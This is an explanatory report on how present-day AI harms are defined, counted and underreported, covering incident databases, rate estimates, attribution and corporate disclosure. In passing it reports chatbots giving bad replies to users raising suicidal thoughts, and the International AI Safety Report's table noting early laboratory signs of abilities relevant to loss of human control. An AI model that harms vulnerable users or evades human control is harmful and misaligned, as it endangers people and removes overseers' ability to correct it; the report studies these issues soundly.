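# Present-day AI harms and how to count them

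## What does it mean to say that AI harms are already happening?

An AI harm is an injury, a loss or a violation of someone's rights that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes. The system may have failed, somebody may have misused it, or it may have done what its makers intended. Some AI systems do a single job, such as matching faces to police photographs or steering a car. Others, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text and code, produce images and voices, and carry out tasks on a computer. Several public collections now gather reports of these harms, but none gives a reliable total.

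"AI is already harming people" can mean at least three things, and public argument slides easily between them.

To say that AI harms are already happening can mean that AI has harmed somebody. One well-documented case is enough to prove that, and there are many. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber immediately suspended its self-driving operations, and regulators opened investigations (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

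It can also mean that AI has harmed a great many people. That claim requires a count, and often nobody has made one. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that human editors compile mainly from news reports. The post called deepfake fraud "a default business model" for criminals. (A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real.) Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale, crediting a "study", but its source was the informal blog post.

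Finally, the claim can mean that present harms deserve more attention than harms AI may cause later. Counting harms cannot settle this, because it also depends on a judgement about values.

### Incidents and hazards

Counting AI harms requires a definition. The most widely used one comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, property includes money, and a ruined reputation counts as a breach of rights.

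An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident but did not. A chatbot's recommendation of a dangerous dose is a hazard if a nurse catches the mistake, and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but the AIID includes some of them alongside realised harms, so "incident" covers more in one collection than in another.

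*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a narrower definition that requires a direct link between what the AI system did and the harm that followed. The OECD's definition includes harm caused "indirectly", so it would count cases that Hoffmann's would exclude. A simple count under either definition would treat a death and a botched refund the same. Perset and Aranda add a higher tier of "serious" incidents for that reason, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

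### From a count to a rate

Suppose a collection holds ten incidents involving some product in one year and twenty in the next. The product looks twice as dangerous. It may in fact be safer, because three quantities multiply together to produce the number in the collection:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting propensity

Exposure is the number of occasions when the harm could have occurred, such as conversations, miles driven, or loan decisions. The harm rate is harms divided by exposure. Reporting propensity is the probability that someone notices a harm and records it. An invented example shows how misleading the record can be.

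| | Uses | Harm rate | Actual harms | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Year two, if a safer product spreads | 40 million | 1 in 20,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Year two, if only press attention grows | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Year two, if the product gets worse | 10 million | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

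All three versions of year two produce twenty records. In the version where the safer product spreads, the number of records and the number of people hurt both double, even though each use carries half the old risk. Someone who sees only the twenty records cannot tell which version happened.

Comparing one year with another partly solves this problem. For the safer product, dividing one year by the other gives 2 = 4 × ½ × 1. If reporting propensity holds steady, it becomes a 1 and drops out, so a trend can be sound even when the level is badly wrong. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) build their method on this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrowing from epidemiologists, who have long tracked diseases through patchy reports. But there is good reason to doubt that the propensity holds steady. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring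 against AI failures, describes two opposing effects, with growing public attention to AI bringing in more reports and growing familiarity making each new failure less newsworthy.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the AIID, which is based on news reports, against a better record. California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions within ten days and total miles every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's self-driving incidents with the official collision reports and found only a weak correlation (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). In the four years with mileage data, the AIID's count stayed flat while incidents per million miles declined. The cars may have become safer, but these figures aren't enough to establish it, because if there were no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope that steep more than a quarter of the time (p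 = 0.27).

Mengesha and colleagues attempted the same division on a harder subject, conversations in which people in the United States bring suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a chatbot. They count a harm when the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. That number isn't available from any source, so they estimated it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disclosed that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It had also graded how well its models reply in difficult cases. Mengesha and colleagues used those grades to put the share of bad replies at roughly 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. They then multiplied these rates by estimated user numbers, assuming that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

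By this count, exposure rose from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm increased about 1.7-fold even though the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%.

The totals are fragile because they extrapolate one company's assessment of its own product to rivals that had published nothing comparable. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, their simulation gave "more use, lower rate" only 59% of the weight, and most of the rest went to no verdict. The 0.15% figure is the prevalence of distress among users, meaning the share affected in a stated period. It does not measure how many of them a chatbot made worse.

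### What counts as one

AI harms can be counted by event, victim, output, conversation or account, and the choice can change the total greatly. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for 2025 cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found twelve entries. Six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests that had drawn bad answers out of chatbots, and three were composite stories, including one built on OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users. Together, the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from two of the composites. A parallel search of the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automated collection of world news, yielded three cases and four harms after they removed duplicates and composites.

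So the figure for 2025 is four, twelve, up to a hundred thousand, or four million, depending on what is counted. A reader learns very little from any of these figures without its unit.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harms as a lower bound on the true number. That is right as long as each entry describes a real harm that AI caused, but some entries may not. A lawsuit is an allegation until someone proves it, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that company disclosures mix harms that occurred with harms that the company prevented, for example by banning accounts in time.

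### Did AI do it?

Attribution is the judgement that AI caused or enabled a harm, and was not merely present. It is hard even in a single case. Suppose an accounts clerk pays a false invoice after a phone call from someone she takes for her director, and the police later find AI tools on the fraudsters' computers.

Perhaps the gang had cloned the director's voice. The clerk would have ignored an email and hung up on a stranger, but she paid because she thought she was hearing a man she knew. In that case, the fraud would have failed without AI, so AI caused it in the ordinary sense of the word.

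Or perhaps the gang had worked this trick for years with a talented mimic, and voice cloning let it call two hundred firms a week instead of ten. Here AI made fraud easier, and its effect shows up in the total number of frauds but may be invisible in any one case. If the gang defrauded 100 firms a year before it used voice cloning and 150 a year afterwards, and nothing else changed, then AI accounts for 50 of those 150 frauds, though nobody can tell which ones.

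Or suppose the gang used a chatbot to tidy the grammar on the invoice, and a human speaker did all the persuading. The clerk would have paid anyway, so the use of AI made no difference.

A newspaper could call any of these an AI scam, and a database compiled from newspapers may then record all of them. Hoffmann's requirement of a direct link includes the cloned voice, excludes the tidied grammar and leaves the cheaper fraud open to argument. The OECD's wording covers the cheaper fraud more easily. The same difficulty arises for whole countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds strong evidence that criminals use AI in cyberattacks, and attacks have increased. But it does not say how much of the increase AI caused, because better detection or unrelated causes could also explain it.

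### Harms that leave no event

Many harms cannot be dated to a particular day, though everything so far has assumed they can. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided dropped by about 6% after several months of diagnosing with AI assistance. No patient in that hospital could have reported this. If a doctor later misses a tumour, the notes will record the missed tumour but not the loss of skill. Researchers found the loss only because they measured the doctors' performance before and after.

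Dependence on a chatbot companion builds up in the same way, over months, in someone who may enjoy every conversation. Lost trust is even harder to detect. If fake videos make people slightly slower to believe real ones, the harm is spread over millions of people, none of whom has an incident to describe. Hoffmann leaves such harms out of her study, along with AI's energy use and the damage that over-reliance may do to education, because an incident database cannot easily capture them. She still thinks they are worth analysing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges that dependency and subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". It also says that none of those incidents includes the child's own account.

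The OECD definition covers a "series of events" and small incidents that accumulate, but people almost never report harms of this kind, so incident records would stay nearly empty however much harm occurred. An empty record is therefore not evidence of either safety or harm. Researchers have to use surveys and trials instead, and these do not always find the harms people fear. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies link heavy use of AI companions to more loneliness, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect.

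### Present harms against future ones

Much of the public debate about AI harm is over whether present or future harms should come first. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoffmann makes a more empirical case for putting present harms first. She studied more than 200 incidents from the AIID and concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Single-purpose systems, such as search rankings and recommendation algorithms, appear repeatedly in these incidents, and a policy aimed only at the most powerful models would miss them.

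That is a fair warning to regulators. As a claim about risk, it is weaker than it looks, because simple systems have been used for longer and in more places, and this greater exposure alone may explain a long list of incidents. A record of past harm also provides little evidence about abilities that models did not have at the time.

People who expect the gravest harms later usually argue from severity. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, does so in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a direct reply to the *Nature* editorial. He appeals to a rule of ordinary risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He does not need to show that catastrophe is probable, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight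 million deaths. But nobody has measured that probability. A critic may reasonably refuse to let an invented number outweigh people who have already been hurt, and Price may reasonably reply that refusing to estimate a risk does not make it small. Better incident data would not resolve this disagreement.

A separate group thinks that some present harms are exaggerated, especially political misinformation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that AI's influence on election outcomes has been overestimated, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed it in 2024. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders likewise argue that the dreaded "death of truth" did not happen. Their analysis of that year's elections appears in Schneier on Security's *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy*. This dispute is about the amount of harm, which evidence can in principle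 settle. Someone who accepts these arguments could still prioritize either present or future harms.

Others reject the choice between present and future harms. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe plausible pathways by which AI systems already in use, or close to it, could worsen previously identified threats to humanity. They do not estimate the net effect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should not draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. If present and future harms share causes, work on present failures also addresses future ones, and there is much less reason to argue over which should take priority. How many causes they share is an open question, and the answer probably varies by harm. For example, a wrongful arrest after a bad face match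 and an engineered pandemic do not obviously share many causes.

The dispute is heated because some people suspect that talk of extinction draws attention away from those whom AI is hurting now. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda and colleagues (2025) explain that this "distraction argument" requires both that talk of extinction has turned politicians towards the future and that this shift crowds out work on present harms. They find the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate problems has held up and in some cases grown. An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi supports this conclusion. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about current harms.

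That is decent evidence about what individuals feel, but it doesn't cover grants, expert time or regulators' attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, see documented harms being overlooked in those areas. A fixed research budget can force a choice between concerns, which a worried citizen never has to make.

### How the International AI Safety Report grades the evidence

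The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the broadest attempt to sort these risks by the strength of the evidence. Its wording separates what researchers have shown from what they have not, though it assigns no formal marks. Governments began the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, more than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

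| Risk | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail, sexual deepfakes | Many documented cases of serious harm | How common and how severe they are |
| Manipulation | Changes beliefs in experiments; real-world use "documented but not yet widespread" | How well it works outside the laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations | Whether AI has raised the number or severity of attacks |
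| Biological and chemical weapons | Models match or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge | How far that helps anyone past the material barriers |
| Unreliable output | Documented misdiagnoses, false legal citations and financial losses | How reliable AI agents, which act with little supervision, are in practice |
| Loss of human control | Early signs of relevant abilities in laboratory tests | How likely it is; experts disagree widely |
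| Jobs | No overall effect on employment in US and Danish studies; signs of decline for young workers in exposed occupations | How large the effects will become |
| Human autonomy | Early evidence of weakened skills and excessive trust in AI | Long-term effects, including those of AI companions |

The assessment's evidence stops before December 2025, and its entries on cyberattacks and loss of control are the most out of date because the models have improved so much since. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope from the 2025 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capability, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The assessment therefore largely excludes cases such as an algorithm wrongly refusing someone a benefit. That omission reflects a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, rather than a finding that such harms are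 rare.

Bengio and colleagues are confident that scams and sexual deepfakes have caused serious harm, but they say that data on its extent are poor. Embarrassment keeps victims quiet, so the share of cases reported is low, though nobody knows how low.

The grade of "not yet widespread" for manipulation needs more care. Manipulation is influence that works by deception or by exploiting a weakness rather than by giving reasons. The grade rests partly on AI companies' investigations of influence campaigns, which found little sign that people shared the material, and partly on a figure for social media, where only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading is classed as AI-generated. Both depend on somebody noticing, and manipulation works best when its target doesn't notice it. Bengio and colleagues report limited systematic evidence that manipulation is widespread, which is a weaker finding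 than evidence that it is rare.

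## How many AI incidents are on public record?

By December 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had assigned numbers to at least 1,783 incidents, according to its *Large language model developers* page. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries, including hazards, at the start of that month. Both rely mostly on news stories, but they find and process them differently.

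### From a news story to an entry

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. To add the story to the AIID, someone submits its web address, author, date and full text through an online form. The article then counts as a "report", which is only a piece of evidence. An editor checks whether the event is already in the database and, if it isn't, decides whether it qualifies as an incident.

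*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the event meets all five requirements, the editor writes a neutral summary of about 500 characters, dates the event, and names the developer, the operator and the people harmed.

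A month later a regulator opens an inquiry into the robotaxi, and three more newspapers cover it. Editors attach all of this to the existing incident, so the count stays at one. By January 2026 they had collected and annotated more than 5,000 reports by hand, on a budget that McGregor (2026) describes as tight in *Funding the AIID*.

The rules on near harm are fairly strict. If a bank clerk stops a woman from paying a fraudster who has cloned her daughter's voice, the case qualifies because someone outside the chain of events intervened. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court, but not if a colleague catches it in a draft. Strictly speaking, the AIID counts public allegations, because its editors do not investigate whether the claims are true.

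The OECD's monitor has no editor at this stage. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily automated process:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads each event's summary and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
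3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

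The OECD's monitor produces between 10 and 30 entries a day (the OECD's page gives both figures). The robotaxi story would probably be entered on the first day. The regulator's inquiry a month later might become a second entry, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), has human reviewers, like the AIID. It also includes algorithms and automation that not everyone would call AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) drew 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. It left out the OECD's monitor because nobody reviews the monitor's entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader.

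### The counts so far

The AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor reached a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AIID recorded for all of 2025.

None of these numbers is final, because AIID editors keep finding older cases and filing them under the year in which they happened. Of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026, at least three dozen are dated 2025, which raises that year's count from 362 to about 400. Another is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021.

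This also means that we can't yet fairly compare 2026 with 2025. The AIID's quarterly roundups do show how fast its editors are adding incidents. They added 108 in the three months to January 2026 (Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*), 109 in the next three months, and 148 in the three months after that. The nine-month total of 365 is already higher than the AI Index's total for 2025, but many of those incidents happened in earlier years.

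The OECD's total also changes, and it can fall as well as rise. Two readings of the OECD page from around the same days in mid-September 2026 gave about 17,629 and about 17,048 entries. Data cleaning may explain the difference, since the OECD has been relabelling everything it collected before November 2024, when it switched to its present method.

Stanford HAI concludes that both collections show a sharp increase in reported incidents, but AI news has grown even faster. According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a survey of businesses that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't refute the rise, because it covers companies' own incidents and not harms such as a pensioner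 losing savings to a deepfake, but it is a reason not to read 55% more entries as 55% more harm.

### Why the two totals differ

Hazards make up much of the OECD's count of 19,565. Of the first seventeen entries on the monitor's page in early December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those were only warnings. In three of these, Elon Musk said in interviews that AI could drive humanity extinct, the Greek prime minister told students to beware of deepfakes, and Denmark's central bank warned about cyber risk. The monitor listed the type of harm for Musk's warning as "Physical (death)". The AIID would normally leave all three out, because it excludes forecasts and general concerns that don't involve a specific event.

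But hazards can't explain the gap in the AI Index, because Stanford HAI filtered them out before arriving at 435 and 326. Some of the remaining gap must come from the monitor's wider coverage. The monitor scans world news in many languages every day, while a few editors at the AIID review reports, mostly in English, that they find themselves or that other people submit.

Some of the recorded incidents are duplicates. On December 2, 2026, the monitor listed as a new incident Anthropic's use of about 500,000 pirated books to train its model Claude, which had led to a $1.5 billion settlement in 2025. The new entry mentions a Croatian novelist whose work was among the books, so a new story about the old case seems to have prompted it. Errors like this inflate the total and place the harm in the wrong year. It is unclear how common they are.

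The monitor's entries from the same week also include milder cases, such as fake photographs that started a rumour that two South Korean actors were dating. An AIID editor might or might not accept this case as damage to reputation.

Stories that cover many cases at once distort the counts in both collections, upward or downward. In 2026 the AIID assigned one incident number to a moderation system at the chat platform Discord that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. It assigned two when scammers sent two Florida families AI-generated pictures that showed their missing dogs injured. Both decisions follow the AIID's rules, under which a bounded operation by one actor can be a single incident, but victims whom the press documents separately usually get separate entries. If a study reports a pattern without identifying any individual case, the AIID files it as an "issue" and adds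 nothing to the incident count, however many people the pattern affects.

### What the entries contain

The AIID's own records have too little common structure for anyone to see trends in them easily. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to fix this by having a language model read the reports behind each incident and assign categories such as the type of risk, the cause and the severity. It covered 1,600 incidents by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

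Deliberate misuse is the largest category of recorded incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, produced when the tracker covered about 1,200 incidents, attributes 35% of them, and 57% of those from 2025, to "malicious actors". Of the 426 incidents in that category overall, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (*TIME*, 2026), which used the same tool, found that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Incidents arising from people's interactions with chatbots, including apparent delusions, also rose in 2025, while reports of misinformation and discrimination fell.

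The technology behind the reports also changed. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often reported. Since then, reports about deepfake video have outnumbered those about all three combined, and did so even before the wave of sexualised images from the chatbot Grok began in late December 2025. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count, while the share caused by incapable or unreliable systems has declined since 2021.

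Reliability failures may have fallen as a share of incidents only because scams grew faster, and their number may still have risen. The fall in "misinformation" also partly reflects how the tracker labels incidents. It assigns each incident to a single risk category and counts deliberate disinformation under malicious actors. A faked video of a candidate can therefore add to the malicious actors category, which grew, without adding to misinformation, which shrank.

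In more than a third of incidents since 2023, nobody knows who developed the AI. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth this is because reporters covering a scam on Facebook or Instagram name Meta, which owns both, but rarely learn which tool produced the fake. So a ranking of AI companies by number of incidents would favour those whose tools leave no visible trace.

That figure will be hard to update. Under the AIID's October 2026 guide, editors should stop using "Unknown" as a label and instead write a role, such as "generative AI developers", or nothing. A researcher who counts the "Unknown" labels next year will therefore find fewer, even if reporters identify no more developers than before.

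### How well language models do the sorting

The accuracy of the sorting in the MIT tracker depends on the model that does it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two experts independently classified ten AIID incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on answers. Eight language models classified the same ten incidents, and the MIT team compared their answers with the experts' agreed ones.

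For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the team used a score called quadratic weighted kappa:

score = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The formula squares each disagreement, so a three-point gap between raters counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Perfect agreement gives 1 and random answers give 0. The two experts scored 0.31 on severity, which means their disagreement was more than two-thirds of what chance would produce. That score is usually classed as only "fair" agreement. They did better, at 0.56, on how risky each system was under the European Union's AI Act.

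Several models matched or beat the experts' level on severity, cause and broad type of risk, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act ratings. The team then had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, study the mistakes and propose clearer instructions. Afterwards, Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level on all five classifications. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when the team repeated a question, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

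This is encouraging for broad categories, but the evidence is limited. With only ten incidents, changing one answer moves some scores by ten percentage points. The team also improved the instructions using the same ten incidents that it used for the final score, though it plans to set others aside for a proper check. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, because the team scored them against answers the two experts had agreed on, but scored the experts against each other before they had talked. Each expert would have matched the agreed answers more closely than the other expert's answers, having helped to write them.

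I would trust the tracker's categories to separate incidents as different as a scam and a car crash, but I would give its severity scores much less weight because two trained people reading the same reports barely agreed on them.

### How editors' choices shape the record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) drew its first entries from a list of links that two researchers had assembled and from the top three pages of related Google searches, according to its own account of its history. Editors' decisions about where to look still affect which incidents it includes. The main groups of new entries in the two most recent roundups compare as follows.

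| Group | Added February–April 2026 | Added May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 |
| Sexual deepfakes and related abuse | 11 | 12 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 9 | 11 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| All new entries, including smaller groups | 109 | 148 |

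Entries on political manipulation rose from 16 in the earlier batch to 25 in the later one, but 14 of those 25 come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press, and then worked backwards to collect earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Without those 14 entries, the count would have fallen to 11.

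The earlier batch has a similar cluster. Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for that batch, and at least nine of its 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. They include fake videos of well-known doctors promoting creams and remedies, and several date from 2024 or earlier.

Atherton discloses this and warns readers not to treat the clusters as measures of how often harms occur in a country or involve a company. The searches make the AIID a better archive because they add cases that people who read only the international press would have missed. They also make its trends harder to interpret, since a rise can reflect a few weeks of searching by one editor. The Kosovo search suggests that the local press in other small countries has reported similar cases, though it doesn't show how many.

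### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026 by a team led from the University of Texas at Austin, is the largest study of AI incidents involving children. It covers 1,331 reported cases in which AI harmed someone under 18 or could credibly have done so. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

Two team members independently coded the cases and resolved disagreements by discussion. For each case, they recorded one main harm to the child, one wider harm to society and one main cause, as far as the reports allowed. Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm to a child, with 316 cases. Together with the 131 cases of sexual exploitation, it makes up a third of the collection. Psychological harms, including compulsive use and self-harm, accounted for 409 cases.

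The team traced 779 cases mainly to how people or organisations had deployed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to a technical failure and 59 to the handling of private data. It concludes that testing models before release would miss most of the ways AI harms children.

That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it depend on assigning each case only one cause. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The team coded this as a technical failure, although it notes that no human had checked the alert before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably have blamed the school's procedure. When the team compared the two coders on 150 cases, their agreement on causes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is the lowest score that supports even tentative conclusions. Their agreement on harms was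 higher, at 0.73.

The total of 1,331 may also include some events more than once. The team removed duplicates but warns that the collections may record related events separately, and 86% of its cases come from the monitor that tends to turn late articles into new entries. The team did not record the country of each case, and its sources are mostly in English, so the figures do not describe children worldwide. They also have no denominator, so they cannot show how common these harms are. The finding that sexualised images outnumber cases of compulsive use applies only to incidents that reached the news, which seldom covers slow harms such as dependence.

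## How much do the public records miss, and can the gap be estimated?

Public records capture only a fraction of AI harms, and nobody has measured that fraction. The two standard ways to estimate unrecorded cases are to compare overlapping lists of cases and to scale up the number of complaints using the share of victims who complain. Both are hard to apply to AI incidents because of the way those incidents go unrecorded.

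### Where cases drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six stages. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was behind it, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, a database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit that database's definition. Mengesha and colleagues attach no numbers to the stages, but invented ones show how the losses multiply. If half of all cases got through each stage, 1 in 64 would reach the database. If one stage instead let through only 1 in 100, the figure would be 1 in 3,200.

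Many cases stop at the second stage because the victim doesn't know that AI was involved. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. A rejected applicant cannot compare the refusal with other people's. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

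Other harms happen in private. When someone talks to a chatbot about suicide, the user and the company usually hold the only copies of the conversation. It may become public if a family finds the messages and sues, usually after someone has died. A person who had a bad conversation and recovered has little reason to tell a reporter.

The press then selects from the remaining cases. It is most likely to cover a case that is sudden, shocking and obviously about AI, with a vocal English-speaking victim. Whether a covered case reaches the AIID then depends on who happens to read the article. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit stories they come across rather than searching systematically.

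Incidents that do reach the public databases often appear there late. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. Among incidents with both dates known, the median delay between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days, and for a quarter of them it was more than 485 days. Any count of the most recent few months is therefore likely to be too low.

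### Why companies keep few records of harm

The companies that build and run AI systems are in the best position to notice failures. Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, hoped they would share their incidents, but eight years later they mostly haven't. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames tort law, under which anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm. A company's internal catalogue of AI incidents lists harms and their causes, and the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it through legal discovery, which requires each party to hand over relevant documents. A more honest and detailed catalogue could therefore cost the company more.

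McGregor thinks this pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might well make products safer, but it would do little to help outsiders count harms.

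This is an informed account of a motive, but it doesn't show how many records companies have avoided writing. Some may stay silent because they fear bad publicity or because nobody requires them to speak. Their silence is easier to document than their reasons. Since 2023, the AIID's editors have tagged official responses from the companies involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that only 5.8% of new incidents had one. It also found that many incidents drew little or no formal response even when a large technology company had both built and operated the system, so uncertainty about who was responsible can't explain the silence.

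### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must by law tell investors about material risks in their filings, meaning risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two separate studies in autumn 2026 compared known AI incidents with these filings, one covering 307 incidents and the other 1,901.

The smaller study came first, in October. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) began with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 and could link 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. They searched each company's filings from the twelve months after the incident. Four incidents appeared with enough detail to identify them, and three more appeared only through a lawsuit or other legal consequence. For 278 incidents the filings had general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they had nothing relevant.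 As a check, they read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents from the last two groups and found no disclosure that their searches had missed.

The seven exceptions mostly involved money or formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its self-driving subsidiary Cruise.

Allmendinger and colleagues published the larger study in November and cite the earlier one. They studied the 1,901 incidents in the three-database pool that involved a listed company with filings both before and after the event. They checked whether the company had warned investors about that type of risk at all, a more lenient test than the earlier study's. For half of the incidents, it never had. The filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and wrong answers, but for only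 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

The "half" figure covers warnings about a type of risk, while the "1.3%" figure covers descriptions of an actual event, so the two do not conflict. The two studies nearly agree on actual events, but they do not independently confirm each other because Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for most of the incidents in both.

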